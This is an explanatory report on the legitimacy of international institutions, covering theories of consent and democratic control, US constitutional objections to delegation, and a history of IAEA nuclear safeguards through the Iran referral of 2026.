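Defenders of an international body argue that if states consented to it, a government that dislikes the result should have negotiated a better treaty. They also argue that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts an obligation. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, compares treaties to contracts. Being able to make binding contracts gives a person more options, and a state that can bind itself to limit pollution likewise has more ways to get other states to do the same.

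Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that state consent is not enough to make an institution legitimate in the normative sense. Many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights. These governments lack legitimacy themselves, so their consent cannot confer it on an institution. Requiring every state to consent would also let tyrannies veto useful institutions.

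The consent of democracies counts for more, but it has weaknesses. Consent is usually thought to need a real choice, and a small democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO because staying out of world trade would be so costly. The link between voters and decisions also weakens at each step from citizen to parliament, parliament to government, and government to international secretariat. And the decisions may affect people in other countries who elected none of the governments that consented.

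Buchanan and Keohane presume that an international body is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. One democracy's objection is not enough to make the body illegitimate, since a democracy waging an unjust war would naturally oppose a body set up to restrain it.

Continuing consent requires more than a signature, and the Montreal Protocol suggests how it might work. In 1997 the parties "adjusted" the treaty to require developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, with some exemptions. Adjustments take effect without a new round of ratification, so the US Senate did not vote on the change. But Congress later amended US law to match the new timetable and told regulators not to go further than the treaty required. Congress had thus accepted the specific duty as well as the procedure that produced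 it.

### The Buchanan and Keohane standard

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution is legitimate if people have a moral reason to respect its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. This standard is less demanding than justice. People disagree about what global justice requires, and if they supported only institutions that met their own ideal, they would have none to work with.

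Besides the continuing consent of democracies, the standard has three substantive criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence.
- Comparative benefit: it must provide something that states could not obtain without it. Its legitimacy comes into doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better and the cost of changing over is reasonable.
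- Institutional integrity: its conduct must not differ grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme is an example of a failure of integrity. In the 1990s and early 2000s, it allowed Iraq to sell oil under supervision to buy food and other humanitarian goods despite sanctions. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold Iraq $34.5 billion of goods. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government and its associates. The most damaging finding for the UN was that neither the Security Council's overseers nor the Secretary-General's office had followed the prescribed accountability procedures.

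An institution need not meet every criterion, but its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. One that protects people from a grave danger might remain legitimate despite poor integrity if every alternative were worse. Buchanan and Keohane would not be as tolerant of an institution that helped to liberalise trade but abused human rights.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria, because its officials control the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require the institution to publish reliable information, justify its main decisions publicly and allow outsiders to question its goals and the standards by which it judges itself. They compare secretive officials to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic inspect the car. The refusal gives the buyer good reason to suspect a problem, even if the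 buyer does not know what it is.

They do not think accountability alone will solve the problem. The World Bank has long been highly accountable to its largest donors, but this does little for people affected by its projects. Campaign groups, researchers and journalists have to collect and interpret information, while national parliaments are better placed to impose penalties. Openness can also prevent agreement, because negotiators who know the public is watching may take more extreme positions.

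The standard is useful because it requires critics to identify a specific abuse, a better alternative, a broken procedure or a refusal to explain. It is less helpful for comparing an existing body with a proposed one, since the benefits of the proposed body are a guess. It also gives the consent of autocracies no moral weight, although a body that controls dangerous technology may be of little use without their participation. If so, their participation has to count under comparative benefit, because the body needs it to do its job.

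### Dahl's argument that international organisations cannot be democratic

In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), the democratic theorist Robert Dahl held that an international organisation is not a democracy and probably cannot become one. He argued that even in established democracies, citizens find it very hard to control important decisions on foreign affairs. An international organisation is larger and further away, so there is little reason to expect that citizens of many countries could control it as well as they control their own governments.

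Dahl thought that people should see such organisations as systems of bargaining among officials and count the loss of democratic control against them when deciding whether to use them. He did not conclude that states should abolish them, but a defender cannot answer him merely by showing that an organisation is useful.

Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, argues that it is more revealing to compare international bodies with what national democracies actually do than with ideal democracy, as critics usually do, because every real government falls short of that ideal. Citizens have limited time and pay little attention to most issues, so democracies give medical licensing to experts and protect basic rights through courts, which majorities cannot easily overrule. If an international body performs about as well as the national institutions it partly replaces,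 he thinks it deserves the benefit of the doubt.

He applies this test to the European Union and concludes that its democratic credentials are well within the normal range for advanced democracies, because its powers and resources are limited, its institutions check one another, national governments supervise it, and it has an elected parliament. He also points out that critics want incompatible things from international bodies. Libertarians think these bodies regulate too much, while social democrats think they do too little to protect people from markets.

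Moravcsik rightly warns against extending his optimistic conclusion too quickly beyond Europe. Few other international organisations have an elected parliament. A national legislature can change a drug regulator's mandate by passing a law, but changing an international body's mandate may require dozens of states to agree. Moravcsik's comparison is a fair answer to people who hold international bodies to a higher standard than their own governments, but it does not answer Dahl's point that international bodies are further from voters.

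A world parliament would shorten that distance in principle, but Buchanan and Keohane consider it unrealistic for the foreseeable future because no worldwide political community regularly debates common problems, and a federation of existing states would include many undemocratic ones. They hope that public justification and open criticism can serve some democratic values without global elections.

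Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), argue that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum as well as good outcomes. Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), likewise call for normative standards for how decisions are made as well as for their results. Erman and Furendal ask for more than Buchanan and Keohane, who do not make global democracy a condition of legitimacy. The two pairs disagree partly about whether to change international bodies or lower the standard when few of them could meet it.

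### The constitutional objection in the United States

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative powers to Congress. American courts have derived from this the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing those powers to anyone else. They have applied it leniently to domestic agencies. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required only that Congress give an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. It struck down laws on this ground in two cases in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected another challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

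Some lawyers want a stricter rule for delegating power to international bodies because the US president does not appoint their staff and cannot dismiss them, Congress pays only part of their budgets, and leaving them may breach international law. Julian Ku, a leading critic, adds that people will not accept a body's rules as legitimate if the transfer of power to it was constitutionally doubtful.

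An American court considered this in a case about methyl bromide. In 2004 the parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, and said that countries should take existing stocks into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule allowing the full amount of new production and imports. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it believed the EPA had ignored the conditions about stocks.

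The group lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judges held that the treaty parties' decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. Treating them as law would have raised serious constitutional questions, because Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international meeting. The court gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty whose parties later agree to lower speed limits to 45 miles an hour, and said nobody would think that agreement had changed American law.

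The judges did not decide the constitutional question, because they interpreted the treaty and the statute in a way that avoided it. In a concurring opinion, Judge Harry Edwards stressed that the parties had filled a gap in the treaty. He thought the outcome might be different if an international tribunal interpreted a duty that the treaty already contained.

Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court considered a judgment from such a tribunal. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of Mexican citizens whom it had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court held that this judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts, but said that Congress could give effect to such obligations through legislation.

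Curtis Bradley, a scholar of US foreign relations law, has proposed a similar general answer, that courts should presume an international body's decisions have no direct effect in American law unless Congress provides for it. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, describes Bradley's conclusion that most constitutional problems fade in light of the relevant legislation, court rulings and historical practice. For instance, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors to visit private companies, but Congress required a warrant from an American judge if a company refused. Ku, in the same symposium on the law blog Opinio Juris, agrees that this approach can deal with most international delegations, but not all.

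The Harvard Law Review note defends a more permissive position, arguing that courts are no better than Congress and the president at telling good delegations from bad ones. If politicians expect an international agency to drift from its purpose, they can refuse to join or insist on safeguards. The methyl bromide exemptions show how much control a government can keep, since the US government could block a decision it disliked. In this report's terms, the parties had barely pooled authority, yet the D.C. Circuit still worried about delegation.

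American law thus allows the United States to join international bodies and accept duties under international law, but makes it difficult to turn a body's later decisions into domestic law without another act of Congress. This protects democratic control, but it also makes American promises to other countries less reliable. The objection has less force elsewhere. Germany's constitution, for example, expressly allows the federal government to transfer sovereign powers to international institutions by passing a law.

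### The objection that strong states dominate

Some critics worry more about whose sovereignty the rules protect than about national sovereignty in general. Rich countries have more votes in international financial institutions, and the Security Council's permanent members have vetoes. Even where states have equal votes, some have fewer real choices. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Richard Steinberg, who found that poor countries consented only nominally to new trade rules in the negotiations of 1986 to 1994 because their alternatives were so unattractive.

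Rules that are the same for every member can also be enforced unequally. Randall Stone found that in the 1990s the IMF repeatedly relaxed enforcement of its loan conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. For Buchanan and Keohane this is a failure of integrity, because the institution departed from its own standards. A borrower without such a patron would have had good reason to think the conditions unfair, even if it had agreed to them freely.

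Defenders reply that weak states would be worse off without the institution. Weak states are usually a majority of the members, and a powerful state that acts alone need not listen to them. Powerful states may also refuse to join without privileges. The Harvard note mentions the Security Council vetoes as a possible example of states refusing to delegate until the design protected them.

This explains why weak states join unequal institutions, but it does not show that the inequality has to be so large. Those institutions should also be compared with fairer ones that powerful states might have accepted. Unequal duties can also favour weaker states. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries until 2015 to end most uses of methyl bromide, ten years longer than it gave rich countries, which had used much more of it. Differences based on past use or ability to pay are easier to justify than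 differences based on bargaining power.

### The objection that industry or experts take over

A body may also come to serve the companies it regulates, which political scientists call capture. These companies care a great deal about its decisions and can pay specialists to follow them, while the public barely notices. Officials may rely on the companies for data or share their outlook. Experts with no commercial interest can have a similar influence if they treat a choice between values as a technical matter that only they can settle.

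The methyl bromide exemptions passed through several stages at which this might have happened. American users applied to the EPA, whose biologists and economists decided which uses to put forward. The United States then requested about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses. Two international expert groups assessed the request, and after a deadlock the parties allowed roughly a tenth less. International review therefore seems to have restrained, though only slightly, a national process that started with the users' own applications.

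The EPA would not publish the size of the national stockpile, which appeared to be at least as large as the allowance for 2005. Its regulations barred disclosure during litigation to keep the figures secret. Without the figures, outsiders could hardly judge whether farmers needed new production. An honest expert panel can still reach a poor decision if companies or governments withhold the facts.

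Officials can also shape the institutions in which they or their colleagues will later work. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) describes how staff of existing organisations regularly help states design new ones. They sometimes gain broad discretion over the design even when they openly oppose what states want. Their influence can be benign, since they may know better than diplomats what works, but it means that states are not always the only ones who write a new organisation's instructions.

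Moravcsik's reply also applies here, because companies capture national regulators too. Moving a decision to an international body may weaken a domestic lobby, or it may favour large firms that can afford to send people to distant meetings. Publishing the evidence and admitting critics to the discussion helps in both cases. Buchanan and Keohane think that officials behave better when they cannot predict which outside group will piece together damaging information. This requires groups with the money and skill to do it.

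### How states keep control and what it costs

In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, the 2006 volume that contains their chapter, Hawkins and colleagues reject the idea that international organisations are either runaway bureaucracies or selfless servants. States can control them to varying degrees. Agents may still do less than their principals want or pursue aims of their own, so states use several devices to limit this. Each of them also takes away some of the independence that made delegation worthwhile:

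- A narrow mandate keeps an agency from expanding into matters that states want to decide themselves. But if a new problem falls outside the mandate, the agency has to wait while its members negotiate, and the savings in bargaining costs disappear.
- Control of the budget allows states to reward or punish an agency. The United States was responsible for 22 per cent of the UN's budget in 2005. An agency that depends heavily on one payer may hesitate to criticise it, and other states may doubt its findings even if it does not.
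- Appointments let states choose officials whose views they know, and short renewable terms give those officials a reason to please the governments that can reappoint them. The same incentive makes them less convincing as neutral judges. States can also block appointments altogether, as the United States did at the WTO's Appellate Body.
- Review clauses make states reconsider an arrangement after a fixed period. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that periodic reaffirmation of a treaty could be one way to secure continuing consent. But a commitment that may lapse in five years is of limited value to a company planning a factory for 20, and each renewal gives a reluctant state the chance to demand concessions.

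The possibility of withdrawal works in a similar way, because an agency that wants to keep its members has to consider their wishes. The Harvard note presents this as reassurance for Americans, since an organisation has most reason to listen to a state whose membership it values highly. This is less reassuring for a small state, because the threat to leave gives most influence to the states that already have the most, even when every member has one vote.

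The note acknowledges a tension between claiming that states can control their agents and claiming that delegation binds the states. Its proposed answer is that both control and binding are matters of degree, and that some controls weaken the binding effect less than others. For instance, a state might keep the power to change an agency's general mandate but not the agency's finding in a particular case.

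Majone's distinction helps in deciding how much control is reasonable. Close supervision does little harm to an agency that collects statistics or drafts options for its members, but much more to inspectors who must report on a government that would prefer them to find nothing. Answering to several states can protect such inspectors, because states that disagree about a finding will struggle to agree on how to punish them, but it can also leave them with no one willing to defend them.

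### What the public responds to

The arguments so far concern whether people ought to accept an international body's authority. Researchers have used survey experiments to study what actually leads people to accept it. They randomly assign people to groups, give each group different information about an organisation, and compare the groups' confidence in it. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups is probably due to the information.

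In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg tested messages from political elites on almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each message praised or criticised one of five international organisations and came from national governments, civil society organisations or the international organisation itself.

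Negative messages changed people's confidence more than positive ones, and governments and civil society organisations were more persuasive than international organisations defending themselves. An international organisation under attack from a member government is therefore at a disadvantage on both counts. It made little difference whether a message was about how an organisation made decisions or what it achieved.

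*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), by Dellmuth, Tallberg and Jan Aart Scholte, examines how organisations' own qualities affect people's confidence in them. It reports an experiment in four countries in different regions, covering bodies that deal with the economy, security and climate. Both procedure and performance affected confidence, including how democratic, technocratic and fair each was. More of these qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies, and fewest mattered for climate bodies.

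This suggests that the public cares about procedures as well as results, but that enough success can make up for undemocratic procedures. An organisation cannot rely on its procedures alone if it performs badly, and may lose support even when it is effective if people think it decides unfairly.

People may favour stronger international authority if they like how it is organised. In *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022), Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between possible designs for the UN. Many supported keeping or increasing its authority over member states, and giving more control to bodies that represent citizens directly. But their preferences also depended on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence.

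Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and they consider a proposal without hearing a campaign against it. A majority that supports a stronger UN in a survey might change its mind when its own government loses a vote. Dellmuth and Tallberg's results suggest that the government's public reaction to that defeat would also affect how people judged the institution.

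## Nuclear inspections: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes civilian nuclear energy and runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2025 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. An inspectorate of this size is unusual, because states have on average delegated less authority for monitoring than for any other function. Governments built it up slowly, after a much more ambitious plan failed.

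### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of a public power company, and one member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, began with the obvious idea that states should promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check.

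They soon gave up this idea. The steps to nuclear power and to a bomb are largely the same, so inspectors would have to guess the purpose of a legal activity. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as check the instruments. Able scientists would not want such dreary police work, and inspectors could not look for processes they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

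The consultants therefore wanted an international authority to take over the dangerous work from national governments. It would control uranium supplies and run the plants that made bomb material, while countries kept safer activities such as research reactors. The plan was feasible because nobody could start a chain reaction without uranium. The plan also made inspection much simpler, because if only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

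Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American proposal to the UN on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept most of the consultants' design but added penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. The treaty would fix these penalties, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

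Baruch had said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once international control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing control afterwards. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to inspection while the United States still had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm on trust.

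Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. Soviet diplomats later objected that international ownership would deny states their sovereignty, and that foreign officials could use it to hold back a country's economy. They also refused to give up the veto, because most UN members were then closer politically to the United States than to the Soviet Union.

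In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's files which show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The Americans considered no concessions on their overall plan either.

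On 31 December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. A milder clause on punishment would probably not have saved it, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and punishing a great power would have been dangerous under any voting rule.

### From single plants to whole countries

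In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency, to which the nuclear powers would give material for peaceful use. Eighty-one countries unanimously approved its statute in October 1956, and the agency opened the following year. Fischer, who wrote *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, is a former official who took part in negotiating the statute. The agency had no right to own or license national plants. By 1958 the political climate had changed so much that it could not begin some of its main tasks, and supplier countries continued to sell reactors and fuel under their own agreements.

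Early safeguards covered individual plants or deliveries of fuel, so a country could run an inspected reactor next to an uninspected one. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union began to seek common ground on arms control. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Its members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material.

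Comprehensive safeguards work much like an audit. The state declares its material, inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, and seals and cameras help them to detect changes between visits. For each part of a plant they calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 519 kg, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error or may need an explanation. This calculation can expose a state that takes material from its declared stock, but not one that uses uranium it never declared.

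Iraq exploited this gap in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. The programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than they had anywhere else.

The IAEA's members then strengthened the system in two steps. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that the agency could demand a special inspection at an undeclared site. The board also asked states to hand over the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, states could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, later became one of the points in dispute with Iran.

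The larger step was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, nuclear research and production of equipment such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice, in some cases two hours, and wipe surfaces for dust that can contain traces of uranium years after the work has stopped. States may refuse the protocol, but about 140 have brought it into force.

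Fischer noticed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when all was well with nuclear energy, and agreed to give it a larger role after a failure. These failures included the violations in Iraq and North Korea and the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The functional demand for cooperation described earlier seems to have been weak here until something went visibly wrong.

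### How a finding reaches the Security Council

A suspicion of cheating passes through several hands:

1. Inspectors find a discrepancy and ask the state to explain it. The exchange can last for years.
2. The Director General reports the unresolved questions to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states.
3. The Board decides by simple majority whether the facts amount to non-compliance with the state's safeguards agreement.
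4. Under Article XII.C of the statute, the Board reports non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
5. The Security Council may impose sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and no permanent member uses its veto.

The agency can suspend its assistance or a state's membership rights, but it cannot impose sanctions. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses this limit in discussing proposals to copy the agency. The Board has more power to make findings, since a majority can declare a country in breach even if that country objects or has no seat on the Board.

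Politics can influence the process early, because the agency uses intelligence from its members, and governments with good satellites and spies choose what to hand over. Its influence is open at the Board, where diplomats vote as their governments instruct. The statute requires the Board to report non-compliance but does not define it precisely or set a deadline for reporting it.

South Korea benefited from this discretion. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and, years earlier, separated plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but never made a formal finding of non-compliance. The quantities were very small and South Korea had cooperated, which may be enough to justify the Board's decision. But South Korea was also an American ally, and governments less friendly with Washington doubted they would have been treated the same way.

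### Israel's credentials

The agency's worst dispute of the 1980s was over a military attack, not an inspector's finding. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. Many developing countries saw the attack as a threat to the bargain that lets states use nuclear energy peacefully if they accept inspections. Romania's delegate told the UN General Assembly that nothing could justify the attack and that nobody should restrict the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

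At the agency's General Conference in September 1982, where every member has a vote, Israel's opponents tried to suspend its membership rights but failed to get the required two-thirds majority. They then challenged the Israeli delegation's credentials, the papers that show who may speak for a country. This required only a simple majority, and they won by 41 votes to 39.

The American delegation walked out. The US government suspended its participation and withheld its contribution, about a quarter of the agency's budget. The United States returned early in 1983, after Director General Hans Blix confirmed that Israel remained a full member.

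Both sides were using the agency in a conflict that it could not settle, so the complaint that it was "politicised", in the older, diplomatic sense, seems fair. The American pressure was reformist in Zürn's terms, because Washington wanted to protect an ally's seat, not to close the agency. The pressure also worked quickly, because no other member could easily have replaced American funding.

The dispute over Israel's own nuclear programme continued. The General Conference of the IAEA (1987) adopted an Arab-backed resolution on the programme by 48 votes to 29, with 12 abstentions. But the resolution did not give the agency the power to inspect it, because Israel had never joined the NPT.

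### A treaty with two classes of member

The NPT lets members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, and does not require them to accept comprehensive safeguards. In return they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members must give up the option of having nuclear weapons and let inspectors check that they have done so.

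India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called it discriminatory. Because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, they did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on selling to countries without comprehensive safeguards. This gave India access to much of the nuclear trade that other countries could get only by renouncing nuclear weapons.

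Defenders answer that the five powers already had their weapons in 1968 and would not have signed a treaty that took them away. They add that a country without the bomb is still safer if inspectors can show that its neighbours have none either. Most countries evidently found this convincing enough, since nearly all joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. But the extension came with new promises of disarmament, and all five powers have since modernised their arsenals.

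The charge of discrimination is therefore strongest against the nuclear powers, which have done too little to disarm. The agency has no authority over disarmament, but this failure still makes some countries less willing to accept stricter inspections. Brazil, for example, has declined the Additional Protocol, arguing that countries without nuclear weapons should not take on more duties while the nuclear powers neglect theirs.

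### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. It declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. In February 1993, after American satellite images had helped convince the Board, the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste.

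North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The treaty permits a country to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, but the Council only asked it to reconsider withdrawing. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which stayed in the treaty and in 1994 agreed to freeze its reactor under IAEA supervision, although it had by then left the agency.

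The arrangement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Governments still disagree about whether the withdrawal was lawful. The agency had been right about the plutonium, and its stronger methods had worked within a year of its failure in Iraq. But the Security Council would not enforce the finding, and a state that meant to build a bomb could leave the treaty.

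### Iran from the first referral to the strikes

Iran stayed in the NPT, so its dispute with the agency has lasted much longer. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Russia and China voted for the referral. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not.

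In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted wider inspections and limits on enrichment, and the UN suspended its sanctions. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. Iran's use of the Additional Protocol changed with its relations with the other parties. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 until February 2006, the month of the referral. It applied it again from January 2016 until February 2021.

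Meanwhile inspectors had found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, and concluded that some had belonged to a secret programme in the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, on the grounds that it had not credibly explained the particles or said where the nuclear material and contaminated equipment now were (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Iran had also stopped applying modified Code 3.1. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, and Iran announced that it would open a new enrichment site, as DW reported.

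Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon also struck Iran's enrichment plants. By the end of June the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and Iran had suspended cooperation under a new law. Iran complained that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

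### Iran after the strikes

In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on how to resume inspections. Iran declared the agreement void after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions. It formally cancelled the agreement in November, when the Board passed another resolution. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, links the cancellation to that vote.

Iran still gave the agency some access. By January 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that the bombs had missed, according to an interview with Grossi relayed in Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. An interim agreement in June assigned the IAEA to supervise the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium. Grossi was confident that inspections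 would follow, according to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, but Iran did not open the bombed sites.

On 9 September 2026 the Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council. It had voted on Iran many times, and the main decisions show how the division among its members has changed:

| Board decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
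| September 2005: finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006: reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025: finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025: demands information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026: repeats its demands | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026: reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The later resolutions gained a few votes, but the Board's membership rotates, so this is not evidence that any country changed its mind. The position of Russia and China matters more, because they supported the referral in 2006, opposed the one in 2026, and can each veto new sanctions. When the Security Council met to hear Grossi in October, both voted against putting the subject on the agenda. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security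 Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The older UN sanctions had in any case returned a year earlier.

The most urgent question is what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, meaning that 60 per cent of it was uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent. As a yardstick, the agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon:

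440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235
265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

This is why Iran was often said to have enough material for ten weapons if it enriched the material further. The agency's guidance calls for checking such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so for more than 16 months. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believed that over 200 kg was still at one site, but it could not confirm this. Grossi reported that the agency had seen no sign of repairs to the bombed plants, but warned that satellites cannot replace inspectors on the ground.

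By then inspectors were visiting only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. On 13 November the agency suggested that Iran take gradual steps towards readmitting them. Two days later Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war had permanently ended. He suspected the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

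### Whether the agency was a political instrument

Iranian officials say that the Board's finding in June 2025 gave Israel a justification for its attack the next day. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend, but it is unlikely to have caused it, because a campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare and Israel had threatened Iran's nuclear sites for years.

Iran has a stronger argument about what the finding meant. The Board had condemned it for failing to account for old, undeclared material. A few days after the attack, Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Anyone who cited the resolution as evidence of an imminent bomb was claiming more than the agency had found.

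Iran also argues that any non-compliance is a result of the attacks. This cannot be true of the original finding, which the Board made the day before the attacks began. The argument is stronger for the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador called safe access to them "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency itself acknowledges the situation is unprecedented. But danger at those sites hardly explains why Iran will not provide a written account of its uranium. In its June 2026 resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board also insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

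The timing of the referral was political. Article XII.C required a report, but the Board waited 15 months after its finding to make one. *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article from ABP Live, counts three times the Board postponed the decision. Britain, France, Germany and the United States could hold the referral back as a threat while they tried to negotiate, and the United States sponsored the final resolution while in conflict with Iran. Russia, China and Iran replied that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Their opposition was just as political, and they have still not explained the uranium particles.

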